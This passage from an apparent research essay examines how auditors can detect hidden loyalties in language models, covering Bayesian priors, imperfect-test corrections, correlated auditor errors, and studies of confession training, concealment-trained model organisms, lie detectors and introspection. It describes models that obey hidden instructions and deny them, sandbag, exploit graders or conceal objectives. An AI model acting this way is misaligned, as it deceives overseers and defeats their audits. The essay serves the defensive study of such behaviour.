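In a challenge like the one in July, the prior probability that a model has a hidden loyalty is high. For sl-organism-a-7b, 80% seems reasonable, since some of the organisers' models may have been clean. A flag with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises that to 92%. So a participant who announces that the model has a hidden loyalty will probably be right, but would probably have been right without running any tests. If the answer key later confirms a loyalty, that alone will be weak evidence that the audit worked.

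Nobody knows the prior for a deployed model, and the 1% in the example is an illustration. No secret loyalty in a commercial model has been publicly confirmed, which could mean that such loyalties are rare or that auditors are bad at finding them. With a prior of 0.1%, the flag from the example would be correct about 0.3% of the time.

Specific information can raise the prior a lot. If investigators know that an executive had unsupervised access to the training data and a motive to use it, a prior of 1% is far too low. The same applies if the model's answers have already made somebody suspicious, but then the auditor must not count the same evidence twice. If three unusually favourable answers about company X led the auditor to suspect a loyalty, those answers have already raised the prior, and only new answers should count in the audit.

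The prior also depends on the claim being tested. If a hospital audits its supplier's model, the prior that the model favours the supplier at all is high, because ordinary commercial models often favour their makers. The prior that somebody secretly installed this preference is low, so an auditor who uses the first prior to assess the second claim will be far too confident.

### Naming the principal

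Naming the right principal is harder than noticing that a model has some loyalty. The name can be correct only if a loyalty exists, so the probability that the name is correct cannot exceed the probability that a loyalty exists, and is usually much lower.

Suppose a challenge model has a 50% chance of being loyal, and 40 principals are equally plausible. Each therefore starts at 1.25%. The auditor tests each name with a test that picks up the true principal 60% of the time and each wrong name 5% of the time. Exactly one name, X, passes. There are three ways this could have happened:

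- X is the principal and passed. The relative weight is 0.0125 × 0.60, or 0.0075.
- The model is clean and X passed by chance, which has a weight of 0.50 × 0.05, or 0.025.
- One of the other 39 names is the principal, the test missed it, and X passed by chance. This has a weight of about 0.010.

The probability that X is the principal is 0.0075 divided by the sum of the three weights, or about 18%. The probability that the model is loyal to anybody is 42%, slightly less than before the audit, because a clean model would typically produce two hits. If a second test of the same accuracy on fresh prompts also flags X, the probability that X is the principal rises to 72%.

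Even 72% is too high if the 5% false-positive rate counts only chance results. The true rate also includes models that favour X without having a hidden loyalty, and the only way to learn how common those are is to test models known to have no such loyalty.

In AuditBench, some auditors saw the evidence and still drew the wrong conclusion. One planted behaviour was growing more enthusiastic over the course of a conversation. Some of the auditing agents received summaries that described this directly, but they mistook it for sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A loyalty auditor could likewise notice real favouritism towards a company and name the company as the principal when the actual principal is the government that owns it.

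### How medicine manages without a gold standard

Doctors also have to use tests whose results nobody can confirm. They call a definitive check a gold standard, and epidemiologists have methods for working without one. The simplest is a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, which estimates how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. Researchers now use it on language models that grade other models' answers, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the derivation. The share *p* of cases that the test flags consists of correct flags and false alarms:

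*p* = *πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*.

Solving for the true share *π* gives *π* = (*p* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*). If a regulator audits 100 models, flags 22 of them, and knows that the sensitivity *s* is 60% and the false-positive rate *f* is 20%, the estimate is 0.02/0.40, or 5%. The regulator still won't know which models have a hidden loyalty, but could use 5% as the prior for the next audit.

The estimate is sensitive to small errors in the false-positive rate. The same 22 flags imply that 16% of the models are loyal if that rate is really 15%, and that none are if it is 22%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when *s* − *f* is small, meaning the test hardly distinguishes the two groups. There is also sampling error. With 100 models, the standard error of *p* is about 4 points, which becomes 10 points on the final estimate after dividing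 by 0.40, so the true share could easily be 0% or 20% instead of 5%.

The two error rates normally come from a calibration set, a sample of cases with known answers, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes. The correction therefore still requires an answer key, but for the calibration set. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of review comments were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly labelled 3 of the other 94 as similar. The researchers then applied these rates to 65,704 pairs, assuming the rates stay constant across the whole set.

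That is plausible for comments from similar reviews. It is much less plausible for audits, because success on AuditBench was more than twice as high for the easiest type of model as for the hardest. An auditor could calibrate on model organisms and clean models, but would have to assume that real loyalties are about as easy to find as those planted in the model organisms.

The correction also fails when the test finds nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that checked the conversations of AI agents handling transactions and caught only about a fifth of the known problem patterns. In one batch it reported no problems. The paper concludes that, without independent human data, nobody can use that result to put a limit on the true rate. In Lamerton and Roger's level 2 audits, both the sensitivity and the false-positive rate were zero in the sample, so the formula gives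 0/0.

### Two tests and two populations

In 1980 the statisticians Hui and Walter showed how to do without a calibration set. Their method needs two different tests and two populations with different rates of the condition. Everyone in both populations takes both tests, and nobody learns who has the condition.

The six unknowns are the sensitivity and false-positive rate of each of the two tests and the true share of cases in each of the two populations. Each population provides four observed shares, which are the proportions flagged by both tests, only the first, only the second, and neither. These add up to 100%, so only three of them are independent. Two populations therefore give six numbers for six unknowns. One population would give only three numbers for five unknowns.

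Each number becomes an equation. In a population where the true share is *π*, the share of cases that both tests flag is

*πs*₁*s*₂ + (1 − *π*)*f*₁*f*₂,

and the other cells follow the same pattern. Multiplying *s*₁ by *s*₂ assumes that the tests make their mistakes independently. In other words, among loyal models, knowing that the first auditor missed one shouldn't make it more likely that the second missed it too, and the same must hold for false alarms among clean models. The method also assumes that each test is equally accurate in both populations.

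Even then the equations have two solutions. Relabelling every loyal model as clean and every clean model as loyal, and swapping the error rates to match, gives the same six numbers. Statisticians rule out the second solution by assuming that the tests flag true cases more often than non-cases. That assumption is usually safe in medicine, but in the first phase of the sandbagging game the auditors flagged benign models more often than sandbaggers. If two teams had both done that, the method would have labelled the two groups the wrong way round.

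The results can be decent when the assumptions roughly hold. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) hid the true labels of two standard datasets and tried to estimate the accuracy of classifiers without them. On census data, with men and women as the two populations, it came close to the true share of high earners in both. On breast cancer data, it recovered the classifiers' error rates, but the true share of cases fell outside its confidence intervals for both populations.

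A loyalty auditor could use challenge models as one population and deployed models as the other, with two auditing teams examining every model. The populations would differ in how common loyalties are. But a planted loyalty is probably easier or harder to find than a real one, which would violate the assumption that each team is equally accurate in both populations. The method also needs many models. With 20 in each population, a cell might hold only two or three, and moving a single model to another cell would change the estimates substantially.

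### Auditors who make the same mistakes

Independence is the hardest assumption to meet. Suppose two auditors each have a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 20%, and both flag a model with a 50% prior probability of having a hidden loyalty. The first flag has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the probability to 75%. If the auditors' errors are independent, the two flags have a combined likelihood ratio of 3 × 3, or 9, and the probability rises to 90%. If the second auditor always agrees with the first, it stays at 75%. If their verdicts have a correlation of 0.4, both among loyal models and among clean ones, it rises to 81%.

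A correlation of that size is realistic for language models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models label the same 1,000 or so items and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. The usual formula for the equivalent number of independent votes is *k*/[1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*], where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation, which gives 2.18 for these nine judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but less than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. In about half of these cases, the judges reported a contradiction that wasn't there, so they leaned towards the same wrong answer.

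Loyalty auditors can come to share the same bias in many ways. Two teams may use the same language model for scoring, and if it scores polite wording about X as leniency, both teams will report favouritism. Claude models wrote or scored a large part of the audits in AuditBench and in Lamerton and Roger's study, so the combined results of such audits are less independent than they seem. A team that reuses another team's scenarios also inherits any flaws in them.

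Preconceptions also spread easily. Some AuditBench agents could read summaries of conversations from the auditing program Petri. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents who read them questioned the model about a third as often as agents without the summaries. Half of those who read them asked about ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which the other agents almost never raised. Agents with the summaries did slightly worse overall than agents with ordinary chat alone, at 30.9% against 35.5%. A second auditor who has read the July participant's account would also be inclined to test the same company and to stop looking once the answers seemed soft on it.

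Auditors who share nothing can still make the same mistake if the model itself is misleading. Baobab's double negatives made its transcripts look suspicious to human readers and also caused false positives in the measurements of internal activations, so two very different methods seemed to confirm each other. Likewise, if a clean model has picked up a harmless preference for X, every competent auditor will find it.

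Repeating the same audit helps even less. A majority vote over many runs improves the result only if a single run is right more than half the time on both clean and loyal models. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), which estimates error rates from repeated judgments by one language model, gives an extreme example. The smallest model it tested accepted 79% of wrong answers on one benchmark. A majority vote over 15 runs of that model would make most of its errors look certain.

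Correlated errors make Hui and Walter's method overestimate auditors' accuracy, because the method treats agreement as accuracy. Suppose two auditors always agree, and each has a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 20%, as before. Both flag the same 40% of models in a population where half are loyal, and the same 24% in one where a tenth are loyal. The method's equations fit these results exactly if both auditors have a sensitivity of 100% and no false positives, and the true shares of loyal models are 40% and 24%. Both auditors are actually wrong about 30% of the models in the first population, but no one could tell this from the data.

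Statisticians can add two unknowns for the correlations, one for loyal models and one for clean ones, but that makes eight unknowns for six numbers. A third population would add three numbers and one unknown, making nine of each. This requires the error rates and correlations to be the same in all three populations, which is a strong assumption for audits of language models.

Separating the auditors is more practical. The second team should write its own scenarios, use a scoring model from a different developer, and not know which principal the first team suspects. If both teams then name the same one of 40 candidates, that is stronger evidence than if both had only flagged the model, because teams guessing at random would pick the same name only one time in 40. But mistaken auditors don't guess at random. If half of them would blame the model's own developer, two mistaken teams will agree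 on the developer a quarter of the time. Agreement on an obscure regional politician would be much harder to attribute to a shared mistake.

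## Confessions and denials under interrogation

An auditor can also ask the model whether it has a hidden loyalty. A loyal model can deny its loyalty, and a clean model can confess to one it doesn't have. If a loyal model confesses with probability *c* and a clean model with probability *c*₀, the likelihood ratio is *c*/*c*₀ for a confession and (1 − *c*)/(1 − *c*₀) for a denial. Suppose loyal models confess 60% of the time and clean models 5%. A confession then has a ratio of 12 and raises a 50% prior probability of a hidden loyalty to 92%. A denial has a ratio of 0.42 and lowers the same prior to 30%.

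A confession or a denial is weak evidence if models with and without a hidden loyalty both usually give it, and both usually deny. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, questioned 14 AuditBench models trained to keep their planted behaviour secret. On average, they revealed it in about 4% of answers under a generic system prompt and in 22% under the prompt that pressed hardest for disclosure. A second set of models, trained for secrecy in a different way, revealed it in 0.3% of answers even under the hardest pressure. If clean models always denied, a denial under that pressure from a model in the first set would lower a 50% prior only to 44%, and one from the second set would barely change it. The July participant's model also denied everything, as a clean model would.

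### Training a model to admit its mistakes

An auditor who is allowed to train the model could try to make it more honest before questioning it. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) do this with a method they call self-report fine-tuning. They collected 385 school-level factual questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and turned them into 770 short conversations. In half, the model answers correctly and then confirms its answer was true, and in the other half it answers wrongly and then admits it. None of the conversations mentions hidden objectives.

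After training GPT-4.1 on this material, Li and colleagues gave it four tasks in which the system prompt contained a hidden objective and an order to keep it secret. In one task, the model booked flights for a conference while secretly favouring American Airlines, even though that airline's flights cost far more. In the others, it tried to share somebody's location, obtain the user's email address or send the user a suspicious link. Control runs had the same overt task but no hidden objective. After each run, the researchers asked the model to choose between a statement that it had hidden goals beyond helping the user and a statement that it had none.

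They scored the answers with F1, a common measure for yes-or-no classifiers. It combines precision, the share of confessions that are true, with recall, the share of hidden objectives that the model confesses to. Recall is the same thing as sensitivity. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is close to 1 only if both numbers are high. Unmodified GPT-4.1 scored 0 because it never confessed. After self-report fine-tuning, the average over the four tasks was 0.98.

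That is a striking result for 770 examples about school knowledge. But F1 depends on how many of the tested cases have a hidden objective, which was half of them here, so an auditor needs the two error rates. The published counts show true confessions in 779 of 800 trials and false ones in 43 of 800, a likelihood ratio of about 18. All 43 false confessions came from two of the tasks, where the rate was about 11%. The paper's text gives a false-positive rate of 0–1%, but the counts match the F1 scores for a second wording of the question, so the lower rate may belong to the first. The error rates from the counts give an F1 of 0.96 when half the cases have a hidden objective, but if 1% did, precision would be 15% and F1 would be 0.27.

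The confessions may not have come from honesty alone. To confess, the model had to disobey its system prompt, and the training made it more disobedient in general. When a user's instruction conflicted with the system prompt, the model followed the system prompt in 61% of cases, down from 72% before the training. Li and colleagues think this contributed to the confessions but was probably not the main cause.

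The bigger limitation for a loyalty audit is that the hidden objective was written in the prompt, where the model could read it while answering. According to Li and colleagues, the confessions reflected what the prompt told the model to do, whether or not the model had done it. A loyalty trained into the weights isn't written in the conversation, and the researchers warn that their results might not carry over to such objectives.

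A confession can also hide the real objective. In a separate test, Li and colleagues wrote the first words of a confession for Claude Sonnet 4 and let it continue, which drew out every detail of the hidden objectives. They then added an innocent decoy objective to the prompt, for the model to mention if it slipped up. Claude mentioned the decoy in 97–100% of trials, and the share of true details fell by 40–48% in three of the four tasks. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mentioned its decoy in only 10–32% of trials.

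### Confessing to an instruction the model ignored

Li and Tan returned to the method in spring 2026 in a study led by Advik Raj Basani, this time with a hidden behaviour that came from training. Their model organism was a version of Llama 3.3 70B. Some of its prompts contained an extra instruction, such as to answer in Polish, written in Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. The model obeyed these instructions and denied knowing about them. This behaviour is very useful for research because anyone can see in each conversation whether the model obeyed. It isn't a loyalty, though, because nobody benefits from an answer in Polish.

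Basani, Tan and Li tried two kinds of honesty training on this model. One was self-report fine-tuning. The other, generic honesty training, comes from Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, who trained models on conversations in which an assistant admits to harmful instructions or earlier lies. Averaged over five test settings, it had raised the share of honest answers from 27% to 52%. Basani, Tan and Li then tested the Llama model on 400 new prompts, 176 with a hidden instruction and 224 without:

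| Honesty training | Obeyed the instruction | Confessed, instruction present | Confessed, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.25% | 0.56% | – |
| Self-report fine-tuning | 7.95% | 58.52% | 27.68% |
| Generic honesty training | 13.07% | 89.8% | 51.79% |

The 89.8% comes from a repeat of the generic honesty training, in which the model ended up obeying 12.5% of the instructions.

The last column shows that a confession is only weak evidence of a hidden instruction under either method, even though both look successful when judged only by confessions with an instruction present. After self-report fine-tuning, the confession rate is 58.52% with an instruction and 27.68% without one, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.1 (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 2.7). If an auditor gives a conversation a 10% chance of containing a hidden instruction, a confession raises that to about 19%,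 and a denial lowers it to about 6%. Generic honesty training produces many more confessions, but its ratio is only about 1.7.

Wang and colleagues had published figures that imply a similar ratio for Claude Sonnet 3.7, which they had trained to do badly at mathematics unless the prompt contained a password. In continuations of its conversations, the model conceded an error after 77% of its wrong solutions and 40% of its correct ones, a ratio of 1.9.

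Even the ratio of 2.1 concerns only whether the prompt contained an instruction, not whether the model followed it. After self-report fine-tuning, the model obeyed in 14 of the 176 conversations and confessed in 103, so at least 89 confessions concerned an instruction it had ignored. In the repeat of the generic honesty training, it obeyed and confessed in the same conversation about 11.9% of the time. If that is also a share of the 176 conversations, the model confessed in 21 of the 22 where it obeyed and in 137 of the 154 where it didn't. The likelihood ratio for obedience is then 1.07, so a confession is almost no evidence that the model obeyed.

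All these rates describe one model in different conversations. To decide whether a model is loyal, an auditor would also have to give a clean model the same honesty training and count how often it confesses. The choice of questions would affect that comparison. After self-report fine-tuning, the Llama model made false confessions 6% of the time on 500 everyday prompts, compared with 27.68% in the main test.

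Some of the confessions are questionable. When asked whether it was working under a side-objective, the model sometimes replied "Yes, my last answer was not the truth", a phrase from its honesty training that doesn't mention any instruction. A scorer who has to choose between confession and denial will probably call this a confession. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) has its scoring model choose between "confession", "no confession" and "other", and "other" would suit such replies well.

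### Honesty training can erase the behaviour

Almost any further training, not just honesty training, could erase the behaviours these organisms had learned. To test whether obedience fell because honesty training taught the model to stop following secret instructions, Basani, Tan and Li trained the original organism on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary requests and answers with nothing in it about honesty. After only 500 examples, obedience had fallen from 81.8% to about 8%. A second organism, which had learned never to say the word "smile", said it in 175 of 200 tests after 4,000 ordinary examples. Changing technical settings of the training on a smaller Llama model didn't prevent the loss.

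In the online discussion, another researcher asked whether behaviours learned from documents would last longer, since such training may change a model's beliefs more deeply. The team tried self-report fine-tuning on an AuditBench model that flatters its users. Before the training, the model flattered in 22 of 25 answers and confessed once. Afterwards, it confessed four times in 25 answers and never flattered. The drop in flattery is too large to be chance, but the rise in confessions could easily be. The model also became very terse, and when asked when the Berlin Wall fell, it gave only a year, 1985, which is wrong. Fine-tuning on ordinary data had much the same effect.

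The strongest objection to generalising from these results came from the same researcher, who argued that the organisms had learned something new and very specific that was of no use in the later training, so it isn't surprising that they forgot it. A behaviour that rests on a change to something the model already believed might survive. The team replied by testing a model that had been trained to believe that the singer Ed Sheeran won an Olympic gold medal in 2024. On 48 questions, the false belief fell from 77% to 29% after ordinary training. It lasted better than the Base64 behaviour but was not very robust. The researcher suggested that part of the drop might come from the style of the Alpaca answers, which is unlike the model's own, and that training on answers in the model's own style might weaken the belief less.

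Other work from 2026 suggests that fragility varies a lot with the training method. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) examined model organisms that withhold correct solutions. Two training steps of two examples each drew some correct solutions from every existing organism it tested. The paper's own, more robust organism kept withholding them through 64 steps of one kind of unrelated training. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) found that a behaviour installed through midtraining, an intermediate stage before a model's final training as an assistant, was harder to remove with later harmless training. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single run.

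A real loyalty might therefore survive honesty training much better than the Base64 behaviour did, especially if somebody planted it early. That would solve the problem of models confessing to a behaviour that has vanished. The confessions still wouldn't necessarily be reliable, because clean models could also confess, and that error rate keeps the ratio down.

Basani, Tan and Li also point out that Wang and colleagues didn't report whether their Claude model still obeyed hidden instructions after honesty training. This is a fair criticism, but Wang and colleagues did consider forgetting. They trained the same models on code, general instructions and web text for comparison, and honesty training clearly did better than any of these. One of their transcripts also contains a much better confession than any "yes", because readers can check it. The prompt included an instruction in a simple cipher,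 which readers can decode themselves, and the model correctly reported that it meant "treat each moment like high drama". Still, the answer proves only that the model could read the instruction, and a capable clean model might have been able to read it too.

An auditor who uses honesty training should keep an untouched copy of the suspect model and repeat the behavioural tests on the trained copy. If the favouritism towards company X has disappeared, any confession comes from a model that no longer behaves like the original. The confession can still be a useful lead for the auditor to follow up on the untouched copy.

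### An ordinary model that confesses

False confessions can also arise without honesty training. In a comment on the results, Alan Cooney of the UK's AI Security Institute said that even an off-the-shelf Llama 70B model confesses to hidden goals. An appendix to *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) gives the evidence and describes three sets of questions.

In the first set, they put 22 yes-or-no questions to unmodified Llama 3.3 70B. They count four false confessions, though their text lists five. The model answered yes when asked whether it had a hidden objective, but no when asked whether it had a secret objective. They put the same questions to the organism that Sheshadri and colleagues had built from the same Llama model to exploit errors in automatic graders. It gave the same two answers, and also claimed to have a secret objective to take over the world, which nobody had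 given it.

The published answers are enough to calculate a rough likelihood ratio. Eleven of the questions concern things that are true of the organism and false of the ordinary model. The organism answered yes to three of them and the ordinary model to four. The ratio is therefore 0.75, which would make a confession slight evidence that the model is clean, but a difference of one answer in eleven is too small to mean anything. There is no sign that the questions can distinguish the two models.

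In the other two sets, the rate of false confessions varied widely by model. Llama 3.3 70B gave false confessions on three of 11 questions about sandbagging, and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so on six. Gemma 3 27B and two sizes of gpt-oss gave none. On questions about four AuditBench behaviours, Llama 3.3 70B confessed to behaviours it had never learned in 31 of 160 answers, or 19%. The rates for two Qwen models were about 1% and 2.5%.

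These rates limit how strong the evidence from a confession can be. If a clean model confesses 19% of the time, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed about 5, even if loyal models always confess. At 2.5%, the limit is 40. A confession can therefore be weak evidence from one model and fairly strong evidence from another. For sl-organism-a-7b, the limit depends on how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct confesses.

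Basani's team replied that they had seen very similar behaviour in their own experiments, and that somebody should investigate which base models are suitable for model organisms. The choice of base model matters beyond their study, because the main AuditBench models also come from Llama 3.3 70B. This base model's confusion about itself may explain some of the false confessions after honesty training. But it cannot be the whole explanation, since the organism made no false confessions on the 500 everyday prompts before that training.

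### Denials that are not lies

Cooney and colleagues raise a related doubt about denials. They reviewed seven families of published model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they are supposed to be lying about. A model can learn a behaviour without knowing that it has it. If it then denies the behaviour, the denial is an honest mistake, and honesty training can't be expected to change it.

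To study real lies, they built 13 organisms whose written reasoning shows that they know about the behaviour they deny. One of these organisms reasons that the user is female, chooses the French word forms to match, and then says it has no idea of the user's gender. Then they tested four lie detectors on the 13 organisms, measuring balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing gives 0.50. The medians were:

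| Detector | Works from | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two earlier methods | Internal activations, or answers to unrelated questions | 0.50 and 0.52 |
| Their own method | Activations when the model is asked if it lied | 0.65 |
| A language model as judge | The written reasoning | 0.82 |

If a detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 is equally good at recognising lies and honest statements, a verdict of "lie" has a likelihood ratio of about 4.6. That would be useful, but Cooney and colleagues caution that the judge had an advantage, because the researchers had selected model organisms whose reasoning revealed that they were lying. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

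### Confessions with specific content

A clean model that guesses at random has an even chance of answering "yes" when asked whether it has a hidden objective. Asking what the objective is makes a lucky guess much less likely. The grader-exploiting organism answered "yes" to the first question, as did the clean model. But when Sheshadri and colleagues ran 100 automated interrogations designed to make the organism talk about the grading errors, it hardly ever mentioned them. A confession that mentioned them would have been far better evidence than the "yes".

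Prasanna and colleagues measured how often a clean model produces the right content by accident. Their method leaves the suspect model unaltered and trains a second model, the student, to imitate its answers to ordinary requests. They hope the student picks up the hidden behaviour more readily than the habit of concealing it. The students and the 14 suspect models were all built from Llama 3.3 70B. Under the most forceful prompt, the students revealed the planted behaviour in 65% of answers on average, compared with 22% for the models they imitated. The 65% figure uses the students' best results from any point in their training, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is.

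For comparison, the researchers trained a student on the answers of a model with nothing planted in it, and chose its highest score in the same way. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, this clean student confessed to the specific behaviour at most 1.5% of the time. Compared with an average of 65%, that gives a likelihood ratio of more than 40, about twenty times the ratio from the Base64 experiment.

When the student was the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the average fell to 18%, lower than for the suspect models, so an auditor needs a student that shares the suspect's base model. The method also largely failed on the models with the other kind of secrecy training, where the students reached only 7%.

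An auditor who doesn't know what to look for will also benefit less, because the scorer in these tests knew the planted behaviour. To address this, Prasanna and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 three of a model's answers and asked it to describe the hidden behaviour or say there was none. It got at least the topic right in 78% of attempts with the students and 38% with the original models.

The clean student confessed more often to two behaviours, fostering an emotional bond with the user and promoting itself, each in up to 16.5% of answers. This should worry a loyalty auditor, because when pressed to name a goal, the student often made one up about keeping users engaged or promoting its developer, a fictional company in this experiment. The students with those behaviours confessed in 100% and 97% of answers, so the likelihood ratio is about 6 for both. Most of the false confessions came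 from the pressure in the prompt, since the model already made them at rates of 9% and 6.5% before any training.

A model that says under pressure that it secretly serves its own developer may only be giving the answer that clean models tend to invent. To measure how common that answer is, the auditor can press several clean models with the same questions and count which principals they name. If the clean models name the developer in 15% of answers and a particular foreign ministry in none of 300, a confession of loyalty to the ministry deserves far more attention than a confession of loyalty to the developer.

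## When a model's report about itself counts as evidence

A clean model that names its developer under pressure has said something false, but it probably hasn't lied. Lying requires knowing the truth, and a language model can produce a fluent account of its motives with no knowledge behind it. A false self-report has at least four possible sources:

| Source | What happens | What would point to it |
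|---|---|---|
| Lying | The model has the information and contradicts it | Its written reasoning uses the information it denies having, or the denial weakens when there is less reason to conceal |
| Ignorance | Training changed the behaviour but gave the model no usable knowledge of it | It shows the behaviour, but denies it as often as a clean model does, however the auditor asks |
| Role-play | The model writes the lines of a character, such as a scheming AI | The answer changes when the auditor drops the story or changes the character |
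| Confabulation | The model produces a plausible account without access to the facts | The content follows the question, so that a different name in the question produces a confession to that name |

A model that falsely denies a hidden loyalty is usually either lying or unaware of it. False confessions usually come from role-play or confabulation, although a model can also lie by confessing to a harmless decoy. It is hard to tell lying from ignorance using outputs alone unless the model shows its reasoning. A single report can also have more than one source, since a model may notice something real and invent the rest.

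### Planting a thought and asking about it

Most self-reports can't be checked because nobody knows what a true one would look like. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) avoided this problem by inserting a known concept into the model. He recorded a model's internal activations as it read "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words, which left a pattern representing bread. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, added the pattern to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. A trial counted as a success if the model named the right concept and reported the injection before writing the word, so that it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own text.

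At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with an injection. In 100 trials without one, it never claimed to detect an injection. The true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3%, so a successful report has a likelihood ratio of at least about 7. Failing to produce one has a ratio of about 0.8, so it is almost no evidence that nothing was injected. The wording of the question mattered a lot. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes in 42% of trials with an injection and 20% of trials without one, a ratio of 2.1.

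Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. Qwen3-235B detected up to 54% of injections, depending on where in the network the researchers made them, and Llama 3.1 405B up to 32%. Neither model identified the right concept in more than 14% of injections. Neither gave a false alarm, but there were only 30 clean trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. "Apple" was the most common wrong answer for both models, making up 75% of Qwen's wrong answers and 21% of Llama's. The researchers conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without identifying it, and then guess a common, concrete word.

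Some of the apparent detections may occur because the injection makes the model say yes to odd questions. At one setting, Qwen claimed in 29% of answers to feel as though it had hands, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so a tendency to agree doesn't explain all the detections.

The most encouraging replication is *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which found that largely separate parts of the network handle detecting an injection and naming it. The ability appears after training on pairs of better and worse answers, but not after supervised fine-tuning, which shows the model only examples to imitate. A version of Gemma 3 27B trained only to predict text claimed an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.

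The paper also suggests that training models to refuse requests suppresses true reports. When the researchers removed the internal direction associated with refusal from the finished Gemma model, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. This lowers the likelihood ratio of a denial from about 0.89 to about 0.39, making a denial useful evidence. But removing the direction requires access to the model's activations, which a behavioural auditor doesn't have.

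Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that in Lindsey's design "somebody altered my activations" and "something is odd here" are true in exactly the same trials. They added trials that left the activations unaltered but used a prompt telling the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported injected thoughts in these trials too. Even when given a separate option for manipulation through text, the models couldn't reliably distinguish it from altered activations.

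The objection matters for audits because an accusatory interrogation is an odd prompt. If a model replies that something has interfered with it, the auditor's question may have caused the interference.

Singh and colleagues also argue that introspection in a strong sense requires the model to represent its own states as states, which accuracy alone can't establish. A rule that prints a warning whenever the activations exceed some threshold would detect injections without representing anything about itself. An auditor could still use such a rule if its error rates were known. The bigger problem for an auditor is that these experiments inject a strong pattern while the model is answering, whereas a dormant loyalty may produce no comparable pattern for the model to detect.

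### Where an invented principal comes from

If a model can detect that something is unusual but can't identify it, an interrogation can easily suggest an answer. The question "Whom do you secretly serve?" presupposes a principal, so a model that tries to answer it as asked will name one. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a prompt that described injected thoughts as strong associations on the tip of the tongue led to more false alarms and fewer detections of real injections than the neutral prompt.

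An auditor can also supply the name directly by writing the start of the model's answer. Lederman and Mahowald wrote the injected word into the model's reply before the test, so that it read "Bread." instead of the usual "Ok." At one point in Qwen's network this raised correct naming from 6% to 24%, while detection never rose by more than about 11 percentage points anywhere. The supplied word was correct in this experiment, but an auditor who starts the answer with "I secretly serve company X" supplies X whether or not it is correct.

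Asking the model afterwards whether it meant what it said is a reasonable but fallible check. In another experiment, Lindsey forced Opus 4.1 to answer "bread" where the word made no sense. When asked about it, the model normally called the answer an accident. When he injected the pattern for "bread" before the forced answer, the model more often said it had meant the word, and it made up a reason. Injecting an unrelated word didn't have this effect. A long conversation about X might similarly lead a model to stand by a confession that somebody else wrote.

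Models also give in to people who insist. An auditor who repeats "we know you work for X" may eventually get agreement, and can't trust the model to report whether it gave in. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked Llama 3.3 70B how often it would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back. It predicted 0%, but it sometimes did so when they tested it.

A model's report about itself can also draw on stories, because models learn from text that contains many secretive AIs. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Gemma described injected thoughts when none had been injected if it was asked to write a scene in which an AI reports on its internal state, but it produced no false alarms in the ordinary chat format. Asking a suspect model to "imagine you had a hidden master" therefore tests whether it can invent one, not whether it has one.

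A model can repeat stock phrases from honesty training even when nobody has asked about honesty. The Llama model from the Base64 experiment replied "That was a lie" when asked to expand the sentence "It changed my life."

People under interrogation can also give false reports about themselves. The psychologists Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel (1996) had students type on a computer after warning them not to press a certain key. The computer crashed, as planned, and the experimenter falsely accused them of pressing the key. Of the students, 69% signed a confession, 28% came to believe that they were guilty, and 9% made up details of how they had done it.

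False confessions by criminal suspects often contain correct details too. Kassin and other researchers warn that interrogators can leak facts about a crime through their questions, photographs or visits to the scene, which makes the suspect's confession seem to show inside knowledge. The standard remedy is to record the whole interrogation, so that others can see who mentioned each detail first. Tracing details is much easier with a language model, since the auditor can save every prompt and start again without any of the earlier conversation in the model's context.

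### Describing a behaviour learned in training

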